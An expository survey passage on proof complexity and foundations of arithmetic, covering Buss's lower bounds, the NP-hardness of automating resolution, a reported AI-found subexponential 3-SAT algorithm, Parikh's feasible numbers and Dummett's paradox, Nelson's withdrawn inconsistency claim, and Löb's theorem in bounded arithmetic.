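Gödel did not prove the linear lower bound in his letter. Buss proved it in 1995 for Turing machines with any fixed number of tapes. Suppose a machine M decides whether formulas have proofs of at most n symbols in fewer than δn steps, where δ is a small constant. We can then construct a formula F stating that M does not accept F within δn steps. If M accepts F, then F is false and has no proof, so M is wrong. If M does not accept F, then F is true, and a record of M's computation proves it. If that proof has at most n symbols, M is also wrong in this case.

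Keeping the proof that short is difficult, because copying out the tapes after every step would take on the order of n² symbols. Buss explains that one can instead divide the tapes into blocks of about log n symbols and describe them only about every log n steps, which reduces the total to a small multiple of n.

Buss also proved Stephen Cook's conjecture that even nondeterministic machines cannot solve the problem in time o(n/log n), that is, in time that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n/log n. Such machines can guess a proof and then need only check it. Both bounds are far below the time that brute-force search takes, and neither rules out the quadratic time that Gödel had in mind.

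### Nearly shortest proofs are also hard to find

Atserias and Müller (2019) show in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that, unless P = NP, finding a resolution proof remains hard even if a program does not have to find the shortest one. Resolution is a simple proof system behind most modern SAT solvers.

Resolution works with clauses, which are variables or negated variables joined by "or". From C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x it derives C ∨ D. To refute a set of clauses, one derives the empty clause, which no assignment makes true. For example, to refute the set x ∨ y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬y, one derives y from the first two clauses, then the empty clause from y and ¬y. Length here means the number of clauses in the refutation.

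Resolution would be automatizable if an algorithm could find a refutation in time polynomial in r + s, where r is the size of the formula and s is the length of its shortest refutation. The refutation it finds may be longer than s, but only polynomially. Atserias and Müller prove that such an algorithm exists only if P = NP. They translate each 3-SAT formula F, a set of clauses with at most three variables each, into another formula G of size r:

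- If F is satisfiable, G has a refutation of length less than r^c, for a fixed c.
- If F is unsatisfiable, every refutation of G is longer than 2^(r^(1/d)), for a fixed d.

The constants c and d can be as close as one likes to 1 and 2, respectively. An algorithm that automated resolution would find a refutation of G in polynomial time whenever F is satisfiable. If it found none within that time, F would be unsatisfiable, so the algorithm would solve 3-SAT.

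G is a modified version of the statement "F has a resolution refutation of length s", written as a set of clauses. If some assignment satisfies F, that statement is easy to refute, because one can show line by line that the assignment satisfies every clause in the supposed refutation, yet it cannot satisfy the empty clause at the end. If F is unsatisfiable, this method fails, and refuting the statement would require showing that F has no refutation that short. Atserias and Müller could not prove that this is hard for the most direct version of the statement, so they added a condition that made it harder to refute.

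This is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, every search method takes too long on some formulas that have short refutations. The theorem does not imply that most short proofs are hard to find, and solvers often find refutations of large formulas quickly. Earlier work had already ruled out automatization for certain stronger propositional systems, assuming that standard cryptographic methods are secure.

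### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time, but not that they need exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps.

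In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so its exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a polynomial times 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps.

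That is still more than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The saving also grows very slowly with n. With logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a million variables, before multiplying by the unspecified constant in the O. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's fastest version searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so the algorithm gives no advantage on any input that fits in a computer.

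For proof search, the most relevant consequence is an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux, which Fortnow reports. If a machine can solve a problem by guessing and checking in T steps, an ordinary machine can solve it in

2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √log T))

steps. Searching for a proof of at most k symbols is a problem of this kind. If proofs are in a format that a machine can check in time proportional to their length, then T is O(k), and the search takes 2^(o(k)) steps, which for large enough k is fewer than 50^k. But if checking takes k log k steps, the exponent grows faster than k and blind search remains better.

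Translating proof search into 3-SAT has a similar drawback. In the encoding by Atserias and Müller, a refutation of 100 lines needs 20,200 variables just to record which two earlier lines each line comes from. Binary notation would need only about 1,400 digits for the same information. An algorithm whose time depends on the number of variables is therefore at a large disadvantage. For the same reason, as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, the new algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which is also NP-complete. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new algorithm is much slower than that.

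Some earlier results on proof search are no longer supported. Mertz and colleagues, for instance, used ETH to show that resolution cannot be automated within a certain time slightly above polynomial. This may still be true, but it now needs another argument. Atserias and Müller's theorem is unaffected because it does not depend on ETH.

### Finding proofs in practice

Buss draws on mathematical experience to argue against Gödel's optimism. In Buss's view, discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, where n is not excessively large. Buss concludes that no machine can feasibly decide this in general.

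The experience behind the first premise has changed. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 even having an AI fill in and verify the details of his proofs seemed a long way off. He had not imagined that within five years AI models would find the proofs themselves. They do this without a general method for NP-complete problems, so mathematics may be less difficult for machines than Buss assumed. But Gödel's machine would also correctly determine when no proof of at most n symbols exists, so a mathematician would know when to stop looking. An AI model's failure to find a proof leaves open whether there is one of that length.

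### A proof budget is not a time limit

A program that searches for proofs of at most k symbols always halts, because it has only finitely many texts to check. But it may need time exponential in k, as blind search does. One example is FairBot_k, which cooperates with another program if and only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate with it.

A time limit is more restrictive than a limit on proof length. A program can write at most t symbols in t steps, so limiting its time also limits the length of the proofs it can find. But it may run out of time before finding a much shorter proof. If P ≠ NP, no program running in time polynomial in k and the length of φ finds a proof of at most k symbols whenever one exists. In a theorem about a program limited only by proof length, we can assume that it finds every proof within the limit. We cannot assume this for reasoners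 with limited time, such as the polynomial-time traders used to define logical induction.

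## 1970 onwards: Feasible numbers and contradictions too long to write down

The earlier sections treat proof lengths such as 10^(10^100) and towers of a thousand 2's as numbers that exist in the same way as 10. Some logicians and philosophers doubt that they do. Paul Bernays pointed out that a few exponentiations produce 67^(257^729), which has more than 10^1757 digits. Ordinary mathematics holds that this number has a decimal numeral, although nobody could write it out. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) opens with Bernays's question of what that claim means.

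In 1959, Alexander Yessenin-Volpin asked how far "and so on" goes when people count "0, 1, 2, 3, and so on". His answer, which Sazonov quotes in *On Feasible Numbers* (1995), was "Up to exhaustion!" He proposed a collection of feasible numbers that contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, but nothing above some fixed number such as 10^12. His position is a form of strict finitism, the view that mathematical statements get their meaning only from constructions that we can carry out in practice.

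### Wang's paradox

Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, argues that such a collection is incoherent. The paradox is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap:

- 0 is small.
- If n is small, then n + 1 is small.
- Therefore every number is small.

If "n is small" means that someone could in practice write down the decimal numeral for n, both premises seem true and the conclusion is false. Forbidding induction for vague predicates does not help, because for any particular n, we can still derive "n is small" from "0 is small" with n uses of modus ponens.

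A strict finitist can reply that for large n this chain is too long for anyone to follow, so it is not a proof. Dummett answers by applying the paradox to the length of proofs. A number is apodictic if we can follow some proof with that many steps. Let M be a number that is not apodictic, but with M − 100 apodictic. (If 100 is too small, a larger number will do.) Now let "n is small" mean that n + 100 is apodictic. Then M − 100 is not small, because M is not apodictic. But a chain of M − 100 steps proves that M − 100 is small, and we can follow a chain of that length.

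In *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, Magidor (2007) disputes both the claim that strict finitists need collections that are bounded but closed under adding 1, and the claim that such collections are inconsistent by finitist standards. In *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, Montesano Montessori finds that some of Magidor's counterarguments fail but that the reply succeeds in the end.

### Parikh's theory of feasible numbers

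Four years before Dummett's paper appeared, Parikh had shown that a formal theory can contain a predicate of this kind without having any short contradiction. He started from PA with extra function symbols for the primitive recursive functions, a large class of computable functions. One of them takes h to a tower of h 2's, so a short term θ can name an enormous number. He then added a predicate F, for "feasible", with these axioms:

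- F(0)
- F(x) → F(x + 1)
- F(x) ∧ F(y) → F(x + y) ∧ F(x × y)
- F(x) ∧ y < x → F(y)
- ¬F(θ)

PA's induction axioms may not contain F. If they could, induction would give ∀x F(x) from the first two axioms and contradict the last one within a few lines. Even with this restriction, the theory, PA_F, is inconsistent, because one can start from F(0) and apply the second axiom once per number until F(θ), which contradicts the last axiom. But this proof takes at least θ steps, and Parikh proved that if θ is large enough, every proof of a contradiction is extremely long.

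To state the theorem, let tow(h, x) be the number obtained from x by applying the function c ↦ 2^c a total of h times. For example, tow(2, 3) = 2^(2^3) = 256, and tow(h, 1) is a tower of h 2's. Carbone's *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (1999) gives Parikh's bound in this form.

**Theorem (Parikh).** Suppose PA_F proves a sentence B that does not contain F. Let k be the number of logical axioms A(t) → ∃x A(x) in the proof for which A contains F, let r be the number of quantifiers in those formulas A, and let n be the number of times the proof uses the special axioms for F. If θ is greater than tow(n × tow(k(k+1)/2, r), 1), then PA proves B.

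PA does not prove 0 = 1, so no proof of 0 = 1 in PA_F satisfies the condition on θ. PA_F is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence, but its short proofs yield only correct theorems of arithmetic.

The false picture of the numbers can even be useful. Suppose F(m) has a short proof. If θ were at most m, F(θ) would follow, which contradicts the last axiom. So m < θ, and we can prove this without calculating θ. Carbone suggests that PA_F may therefore have shorter proofs than PA for some true statements.

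### Cut elimination

Parikh proved the theorem with a method for removing quantifiers that goes back to David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann. Dragalin later used cut elimination, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1935. In Gentzen's proof system, the cut rule allows lemmas. A proof can establish A and then use A to prove C, even if A does not appear in C. A proof without the rule contains only parts of the theorem, possibly with different terms. Gentzen showed that every proof can be converted into one without cuts.

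The conversion repeats the proof of a lemma each time the original proof used it. One of Carbone's examples shows how much this can lengthen a proof. The first lemma is that F(x) implies F(x²) for every x. Applying it to x and then to x² gives a second lemma, that F(x) implies F(x⁴). Applying the second lemma to x and then to x⁴ gives F(x¹⁶), and so on. Each lemma takes about ten lines, and 10n + 7 lines are enough to prove F(2^(2^(2^n))). For n = 4, 47 lines are enough to prove F(2^65536). Without lemmas, the proof has to square 16 times in this case, and 2^n times in general.

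These lemmas have only one quantifier. Lemmas with more deeply nested quantifiers can add further exponentials. According to Pudlak, if a proof has size s and its formulas have depth at most d, then it has a cut-free version whose size is at most a tower of exponentials with s at the top and a height proportional to d.

Pudlak's sketch of why contradictions in PA_F are long is easiest to follow if F is closed only under adding 1:

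1. Suppose there is a contradiction of s symbols. Eliminating cuts gives a proof whose size is at most a tower of roughly s 2's.
2. Replace existential quantifiers in the axioms by function symbols that pick out examples. The cut-free proof then yields a finite list of instances of the axioms, about particular numbers, that contradict one another by propositional logic alone.
3. If θ is larger than the cut-free proof, the list has fewer than θ instances of F(a) → F(a + 1). So there is a number i below θ for which F(i) → F(i + 1) is not on the list.
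4. Interpret F(x) as "x is at most i". Then F(0) and ¬F(θ) are true. The only false instance of the second axiom is F(i) → F(i + 1), which is not on the list. The axioms of arithmetic are true as well, so everything on the list is true, and the list cannot contain a contradiction.

The argument still works if we replace PA by the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. So a short proof in PA_F cannot end in a false sentence B that does not contain F, because adding the true sentence ¬B would produce a short proof of a contradiction. If F is also closed under addition and multiplication, θ only needs to be a little larger.

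### How definable cuts reach large numbers quickly

A modest θ, such as 2^1000, cannot replace the very large bound in step 1, because PA_F then has a short contradiction. Closure under multiplication gives F(2^1024) from F(2) in ten squarings, and F(2^1000) follows. Even if F is closed only under adding 1, a construction by Robert Solovay gives a proof of F(2^1000) that is almost as short.

It uses definable cuts, which have nothing to do with the cut rule. A definable cut is a formula that provably holds of 0, holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, and holds of every number below one of which it holds. It need not provably hold of every number. In PA_F, the predicate F has these properties. Any cut φ can be shortened as follows:

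1. Let ψ(x) be the formula "for every z, if φ(z), then φ(z + x)".
2. ψ(0) is trivially true. If ψ(x) holds, so does ψ(x + 1), because φ(z) implies φ(z + x), which implies φ(z + x + 1).
3. If ψ(x) and ψ(y) hold, then φ(z) implies φ(z + x), which implies φ(z + x + y). So ψ(x + y) holds, and ψ is closed under addition.
4. Let φ₁(x) be ψ(2^x). Then φ₁(0) is ψ(1), which holds. If φ₁(x) holds, then adding 2^x to itself gives ψ(2^(x+1)), which is φ₁(x + 1).
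5. So φ₁ is again a cut. Taking z = 0 shows that φ₁(x) implies φ(2^x).

None of these steps uses induction on φ, so they also work for F. Shortening F once gives F₁, and shortening F₁ gives F₂. Ten steps lead from F₂(0) to F₂(10), which implies F₁(1024) and therefore F(2^1024). With a third round, proving F₃(4) takes only four steps, and it implies F₂(16), then F₁(65,536) and finally F(2^65536). In general, n rounds give F for a tower of n 2's.

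F_n contains 2^n copies of F when written out, because ψ contains φ twice. For n = 1000 that is far too many to write down. Solovay avoided this growth using the same kind of rewriting that keeps the sentences Dₙ short in Presburger arithmetic. Pudlak shows that the entire proof then has length polynomial in n.

Cut elimination can therefore lengthen a proof this much. Solovay's proof reaches a tower of n 2's in length polynomial in n, whereas a cut-free proof needs a separate instance of F(a) → F(a + 1) for every number below the tower.

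We can now tell which θ are large enough to make every contradiction too long to write down. If θ is a tower of h 2's, the shortest contradiction has at least roughly h symbols and at most polynomially many in h. For 10^12, 10^100 or 2^1000, a person could write out a contradiction. For a tower of 1,000 2's, a computer could still produce one. For a tower of 2^100 2's, a contradiction needs at least about 10^30 symbols, which is more than anyone will ever produce.

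So Dummett is right about any bound that a strict finitist would naturally choose, and the contradiction can be derived without his long chain of steps. He is wrong if he means that every bounded predicate closed under adding 1 leads to a contradiction that someone could write down. But F avoids this only because θ is so large that PA_F also proves that a tower of 1,000 2's is feasible, and nobody would call that number feasible.

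### Can such a theory mean anything?

Sazonov therefore considers PA_F only a first approximation. He wants a theory in which 2^1024 is too large, so he changes the logic. His theory FEAS has symbols for 0, 1, addition, order and the base-2 logarithm rounded down. Its main axiom is that log₂ log₂ y < 10 for every y, so every number is below 2^1024. Proofs must be normal, the counterpart of cut-free, and their terms must be short enough to write down. The value of a term in this language never exceeds its length, so a normal proof of a contradiction would have to contain a term of more than 2^1000 symbols.

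A number x is a middle number if x ≤ log₂ y for some y other than 0. FEAS proves that 0 is a middle number, that x + 1 is one whenever x is, and that 1024 is not. Chaining these results would give a contradiction, but the chain is not a normal proof. FEAS also proves that x + 1 is *not* always a middle number when x is. So it proves a sentence and its negation, but this does not make every sentence provable.

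Because proofs must be normal, modus ponens is not always allowed and implication is not transitive. Sazonov defends this with the everyday example of a baby, who will still be a baby in a month but not in a hundred months. He admits that the restriction to normal proofs seems too strong. The theory is also fragile, since adding a function symbol for doubling produces a contradiction with terms of only about 1,000 symbols.

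Both theories face a more basic objection. Logicians usually explain what a theory is about by describing a structure in which its axioms are true, and an inconsistent theory has no such structure. Sazonov accepts this in *feasibility*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, but regards the mere fact that Parikh formalised feasibility as Parikh's most important achievement. The proof of Parikh's theorem does interpret F as "at most i" for each short proof, but i depends on the short proof, so F has no single meaning across all of them.

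Mannucci and Cherubin (2008), in *Model Theory of Ultrafinitism I*, try to give a semantics in which theories without feasible contradictions have the same standing as consistent ones. Their semantics uses initial segments of the natural numbers with fuzzy boundaries.

Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, instead uses nonstandard models of weak theories of arithmetic. These contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … followed by further elements that are larger than all of them. The ordinary numbers are thus bounded above, even though they are closed under adding 1. This shows that a predicate can be closed and bounded without contradiction, which answers Dummett's general charge. But it does not give PA_F a model, because θ has a definite value that one could reach by counting from 0, so it is an ordinary number.

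Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, interpret "possible in practice" as "computable in polynomial time" instead of looking for a boundary among the numbers. This avoids the heap paradox because it concerns how fast the work grows, not whether a particular number is too large. Sazonov had already raised a difficulty for this kind of approach, using a version of chess with two moves per turn and a limit of 100 moves. White has a strategy that never loses, because otherwise Black would have a winning strategy, and White could take it over by moving a knight out and back on the first turn. This proof does not show how to play the strategy. Polynomial time cannot describe what is missing, because any amount of computation on a fixed 8 × 8 board counts as a constant.

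A person who rejects very large numbers can still ask whether PA is safe to use. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, suggests that such a person might not understand "PA is consistent" but could understand "every PA proof of a contradiction has more than n symbols", for some feasible n. A proof of that statement could persuade them to stop looking for contradictions, if they trust the theory used to prove it. PA has such proofs of length polynomial in n, but PA is the theory in doubt. Pudlák and others conjecture that no polynomial bounds the length of these proofs in weaker theories. If so, any proof short enough to read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself.

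### Nelson's proof that arithmetic is inconsistent

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, rejected the usual view of the natural numbers and had developed much of arithmetic inside definable cuts of the weak theory Q. In 2011 he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, and with it a small fragment of primitive recursive arithmetic, which most logicians are confident is consistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

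Nelson's strategy relied on a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's. For every consistent theory T of the relevant kind, there is a number l such that T never proves that printing a particular string requires a program longer than l bits. Otherwise a program could search the proofs in T for such a statement and print the string it mentions. If l is large enough, this search program is itself shorter than l bits, so the statement T proved would be false.

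In 2010 Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz used Chaitin's theorem to give a new proof of the second incompleteness theorem. There are 2^(l+1) strings of l + 1 bits but fewer programs of at most l bits, so at least one string has no short program. Suppose there is exactly one. Running the short programs would eventually print all the others, so T could prove that the remaining string has no short program, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. Hence there are at least two. The same reasoning gives at least three, and so on, until there are more than 2^(l+1), which is impossible. Each stage assumes that T is consistent, so a theory that proved its own consistency could carry out the whole argument and would be inconsistent.

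Nelson's theory could not prove its own consistency, but it could prove that no contradiction arises in proofs whose complexity, measured by features such as the nesting of quantifiers, stays below a given limit. He hoped that a series of these partial results, each with a higher limit, would be enough.

Tao explained the problem in a comment on the blog The n-Category Café. If the argument may use only proofs below a certain limit, the search program has to contain that limit. The argument passes through more than 2^l limits, and some of them take more than l bits to specify. The search program is then too long for Chaitin's theorem to apply for that l. Leaving out the limit would keep the program short, but the argument would then need the consistency of the whole theory, and by the second incompleteness theorem the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

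After withdrawing the proof, Nelson still described the consistency of PA as "an open problem". Chow replies that it is a theorem by the usual standards of mathematics, since set theory proves it. He adds that anyone who rejects all the known proofs must also reject a good deal of ordinary mathematics.

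## 1971 to 2026: Bounded arithmetic and reasoning in polynomial time

Parikh's 1971 paper gives two ways to deal with numbers too large to write down. The first adds a predicate for feasible numbers to PA. The second instead weakens induction until the theory can no longer prove that exponentials always exist. The result was the first theory of bounded arithmetic, a family whose later members correspond to complexity classes such as polynomial time. These theories let us ask whether Gödel's and Löb's theorems still hold when all the concepts in a proof have to be efficient.

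### Induction without exponentials

PA proves by induction that 2^x exists for every x, because 2^0 is 1, and if y is 2^x, then y + y is 2^(x+1). The induction formula is "there is a y equal to 2^x", which puts no limit on y. Parikh allowed induction only for bounded formulas, in which every quantifier has the form ∃y ≤ t or ∀y ≤ t, where t is a term without y, such as x·x + 3. For example, "x is composite" is a bounded formula, because the factors of x are at most x. Logicians write Δ₀ for the class of bounded formulas and IΔ₀ for the theory with PA's basic axioms but only this restricted induction.

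**Parikh's theorem.** If A(x, y) is a bounded formula and IΔ₀ proves ∀x∃y A(x, y), then for some fixed k, IΔ₀ also proves that every x has such a y with y ≤ x^k + k.

One proof uses nonstandard models, with their extra elements above the ordinary numbers:

1. Suppose no k works. Then some model of IΔ₀ has an element a such that A(a, y) is false for every y ≤ a^k + k, whichever ordinary number k is.
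2. Throw away every element that is larger than all of the bounds a^k + k. Sums and products of the remaining elements are still there.
3. A bounded formula about the remaining elements involves only elements below them, so it keeps its truth value. Induction for bounded formulas therefore still holds, and what remains is a model of IΔ₀.
4. In this smaller model no y at all satisfies A(a, y), so IΔ₀ does not prove ∀x∃y A(x, y).

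A bounded formula can express "y = 2^x", but IΔ₀ cannot prove that 2^x exists for every x, because 2^x eventually exceeds x^k + k for every k. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) credits Parikh with tracing the problem of infeasible numbers to the logical form of induction, and not only to fast-growing functions.

### Theories for polynomial time

Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input. Let |x| be the number of binary digits of x. The number x^k has only about k times as many digits as x, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can produce an output with |x|² digits. IΔ₀ is therefore too restrictive for polynomial time. It is also inconvenient for reasoning about formulas, because substituting a term of 100 symbols for a variable that occurs 100 times produces a formula of about 10,000 symbols.

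In 1975, Stephen Cook introduced PV, a theory designed for polynomial time, with a function symbol for every polynomial-time algorithm. Following a 1965 theorem of Alan Cobham, PV builds these functions from a few simple ones by composition and a restricted form of recursion. To define a new function f by recursion, one gives its value at 0, a rule that uses functions already constructed to compute f(y) from y and f(⌊y/2⌋), and an existing function that f never exceeds. Halving y and rounding down removes its last binary digit, so the recursion takes only |y| steps. The bound is needed because even a few steps can produce a huge number. If each step squared the previous value, the length would double every time, and the final value would have more than y digits.

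PV₁, the first-order version of PV, proves ordinary induction for any property φ that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If φ(0) is true and φ(a) is false, binary search finds a number b for which φ(b) is true and φ(b + 1) is false. The search takes about |a| steps, so PV₁ has a function symbol for it.

*Bounded Arithmetic* (Buss, 1986) introduced a hierarchy of theories in a smaller language. The language includes the smash function x # y = 2^(|x|·|y|), whose value has about |x|·|y| binary digits. For example, 1000 has 10 binary digits, so 1000 # 1000 is 2^100. Composing smash with itself gives numbers whose length is any fixed polynomial in |x|, but never exponential. In the lecture slides *Bounded Arithmetic I*, Buss gives substitution into formulas as one reason for including smash.

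The most important of these theories is S¹₂. Its induction axioms are

φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(⌊x/2⌋) → φ(x)] → ∀x φ(x)

for every Σᵇ₁ formula φ. In essence, such a formula states that there is a y below some bound for which a polynomial-time check succeeds. These formulas define exactly the properties in NP, with y as the certificate. To reach 10^12 from 0, this form of induction takes 40 steps, where ordinary induction takes 10^12.

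### Reading an algorithm off a proof

Buss's witnessing theorem connects S¹₂ with polynomial time. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, states it as follows.

**Theorem (Buss).** If φ is a Σᵇ₁ formula and S¹₂ proves ∀x∃y φ(x, y), then some polynomial-time algorithm computes, for every x, a number y such that φ(x, y) is true.

Division with remainder is a simple example. In Presburger arithmetic, ordinary induction proved that every x has a quotient and a remainder on division by d, by going from x to x + 1. Read as an algorithm, that proof counts up to x, which takes far too long if x has 300 digits. S¹₂ has to get from ⌊x/2⌋ to x instead. Suppose ⌊x/2⌋ = qd + r with r < d, and let b be the last binary digit of x. Then

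x = 2⌊x/2⌋ + b = (2q)d + (2r + b)

If 2r + b is less than d, the new quotient is 2q and the new remainder is 2r + b. Otherwise 2r + b is less than 2d, so the quotient is 2q + 1 and the remainder is 2r + b − d. This is long division in binary. To divide 100 by 7, the algorithm goes through 1, 3, 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100. Dividing the last four by 7 gives quotients 1, 3, 7 and 14 and remainders 5, 4, 1 and 2. Dividing a number with 300 decimal digits takes about 1,000 steps.

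Oliveira (2025), in *Meta-Mathematics of Computational Complexity Theory*, works through a less obvious case. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. PV₁ proves that any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that computes parity has at least n^(3/2) leaves (occurrences of variables), which is 1,000 when n = 100. By the witnessing theorem, there must be a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any smaller formula and finds an input on which it is wrong.

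The proof gives an algorithm for finding an input on which the formula fails to compute parity. The algorithm can always fix one of the n variables so that the number of leaves falls to at most (1 − 1/n)^(3/2) times what it was. A formula with fewer than n^(3/2) leaves then has fewer than (n − 1)^(3/2), so the same step works again with n − 1 variables. Eventually no leaves remain and the formula is constant, while at least one variable is still free. The algorithm then sets the free variables so that the parity of the whole input differs from that constant.

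The witnessing theorem also shows that S¹₂ cannot prove certain statements if certain problems are hard. The Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena algorithm tests in polynomial time whether a number is prime. If S¹₂ proved that every number above 1 that fails the test has a divisor other than 1 and itself, a polynomial-time algorithm could find such divisors, and so factor every number. So if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, S¹₂ does not prove this true statement, although PA does.

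### One proof for all lengths, or one for each

Cook also showed how to turn a PV₁ proof into a family of propositional proofs. Suppose PV₁ proves ∀x ψ(x), where ψ is a property that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For each n, a propositional formula Gₙ states that ψ is true of all numbers with at most n binary digits. Its variables stand for the digits of x and for intermediate results of the check. If ψ states that addition is commutative, for example, some variables stand for the digits of the two numbers and others for the carries.

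Cook proved that the formulas Gₙ have extended Frege proofs of length polynomial in n. Extended Frege is an ordinary propositional calculus with modus ponens in which a proof can also introduce new variables as abbreviations for formulas. Without abbreviations, a proof would have to write out an intermediate result every time the check used it. Buss's work implies that the translation also applies to S¹₂. *Quantified propositional calculi and narrow implicit proofs* (2026) therefore recommends thinking of a proof in either theory as a very compact description of a family of short extended Frege proofs.

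If some Gₙ had no extended Frege proofs of polynomial length, it would follow that PV₁ does not prove ∀x ψ(x). Nobody has yet proved such a lower bound for any family of tautologies, but it would have a striking consequence for P versus NP. Suppose PV₁ proved that a particular polynomial-time algorithm g solves SAT, in the sense that if any assignment satisfies a formula F, then g(F) does. Take a tautology H and apply this to ¬H:

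1. By the translation, extended Frege has a short proof that if an assignment x satisfies ¬H, then g(¬H) satisfies it too.
2. Since H is a tautology, g(¬H) does not satisfy ¬H. A short proof can verify this by calculating g(¬H) and evaluating the formula.
3. Therefore no x satisfies ¬H, which gives a short proof of H.

So every tautology would have a short extended Frege proof. If some tautologies have no short proof, PV₁ cannot prove P = NP in this form, even if P = NP is true.

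Cook's translation has only a partial converse. Short proofs of G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on do not by themselves give a PV₁ proof of ∀x ψ(x), because the propositional proofs may have nothing in common. But PV₁ proves that extended Frege is sound, so if PV₁ also proves that every Gₙ has an extended Frege proof, it proves ∀x ψ(x).

### Löb's theorem without exponentiation

Berarducci and Verbrugge (1993) note in *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic* that the three derivability conditions hold for any reasonable theory at least as strong as S¹₂, provided that codes are efficient and numerals are binary. For D1, if m codes a proof of φ, then according to Pudlák, S¹₂ can verify this with a proof of length polynomial in the lengths of m and φ. D3 requires S¹₂ to prove that such a verification always exists. The code of the verification is much larger than m, but its length is polynomial in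 |m|, and the smash function guarantees that numbers of that length exist.

The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem therefore works without change. S¹₂ proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ, and it does not prove its own consistency. Restricting a theory to efficient concepts does not remove either obstacle. This does not yet answer the question about reasoners with a proof budget, because S¹₂ limits the numbers its proofs can construct but not the length of those proofs, and □φ still refers to proofs of any length.

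Some of what PA can prove is lost in bounded arithmetic. PA proves σ → □σ for every sentence σ stating that some number passes a finite check, including sentences of the form □φ. Berarducci and Verbrugge work in IΔ₀ + Ω₁, which adds to IΔ₀ an axiom with the same effect as the smash function. This theory proves σ → □σ for Σᵇ₁ formulas, which is enough for D3. The difficulty arises when the check is a long search, as in "no y ≤ x has property θ". The search may go through x cases, which is exponentially many in |x|.

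Properties of this kind are in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a machine can check in polynomial time. Being a tautology is an example, because an assignment that makes a formula false certifies that the formula is not a tautology. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) cites a proof that if S¹₂ proved π(x) → □π(x) for all coNP properties π and all x, then NP would equal coNP. Parikh's theorem, adapted to S¹₂, would bound the proof of π(x) by a number whose length is polynomial in |x|. Since S¹₂ proves only true statements, that proof would be a short certificate that π(x) is true.

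This gap affects the general laws of provability. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem imply every law of the box that PA satisfies for all sentences. Weaker theories could satisfy additional laws. Solovay's proof relies on sentences such as "A has a proof with a smaller code than any proof of B". PA proves that if such a sentence is true, it is provable, since one can check that no number smaller than the code of A's proof codes a proof of B. Verbrugge showed that IΔ₀ + Ω₁ cannot prove this in general unless NP = coNP.

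Even a proof that NP ≠ coNP would not settle the matter, because Solovay's argument needs the step only for particular sentences, and IΔ₀ + Ω₁ might be able to carry it out for those. Berarducci and Verbrugge therefore tried to do without the step. Solovay refutes each false law by translating a finite tree of possible situations into arithmetical sentences. Berarducci and Verbrugge managed this translation for every tree that does not contain a certain six-node tree with two branches, which excludes many candidates for additional laws, but not all. If there is an additional law, IΔ₀ + Ω₁ cannot prove the theorem of Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam on polynomial equations. In 2020 *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* still described the question as open.

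### Stronger and weaker than S¹₂

The axiom exp states that 2^x exists for every x. The theory IΔ₀ + exp can carry out exhaustive searches, so it no longer has the difficulty with σ → □σ. But Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris proved in 1987 that IΔ₀ + exp does not even prove the consistency of Robinson arithmetic Q, which has no induction. Buss classes results like this as strong incompleteness theorems, because Gödel's second theorem shows only that a theory does not prove its own consistency.

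The natural way to prove Q consistent is to eliminate cuts from a supposed proof of a contradiction and then show that no cut-free proof can end in one. IΔ₀ + exp can carry out the second step but not the first. Cut elimination can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials whose height depends on the proof, whereas exp provides only a fixed number of exponentials in any one argument. Pudlak therefore distinguishes the usual concept of consistency from cut-free consistency in weak theories.

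Wilkie and Paris's theorem also rules out every other approach. Suppose IΔ₀ + exp proved that Q is consistent. The proof would need only a fixed number m of repeated exponentials. Q can define a cut whose members all allow m exponentials, using the shortening method that gave F(2^1000). Q would then prove that no number in this cut codes a contradiction in Q. But in 1985 Pudlák published a strengthened form of Gödel's second theorem, which implies that a consistent theory cannot prove even this restricted form of its own consistency.

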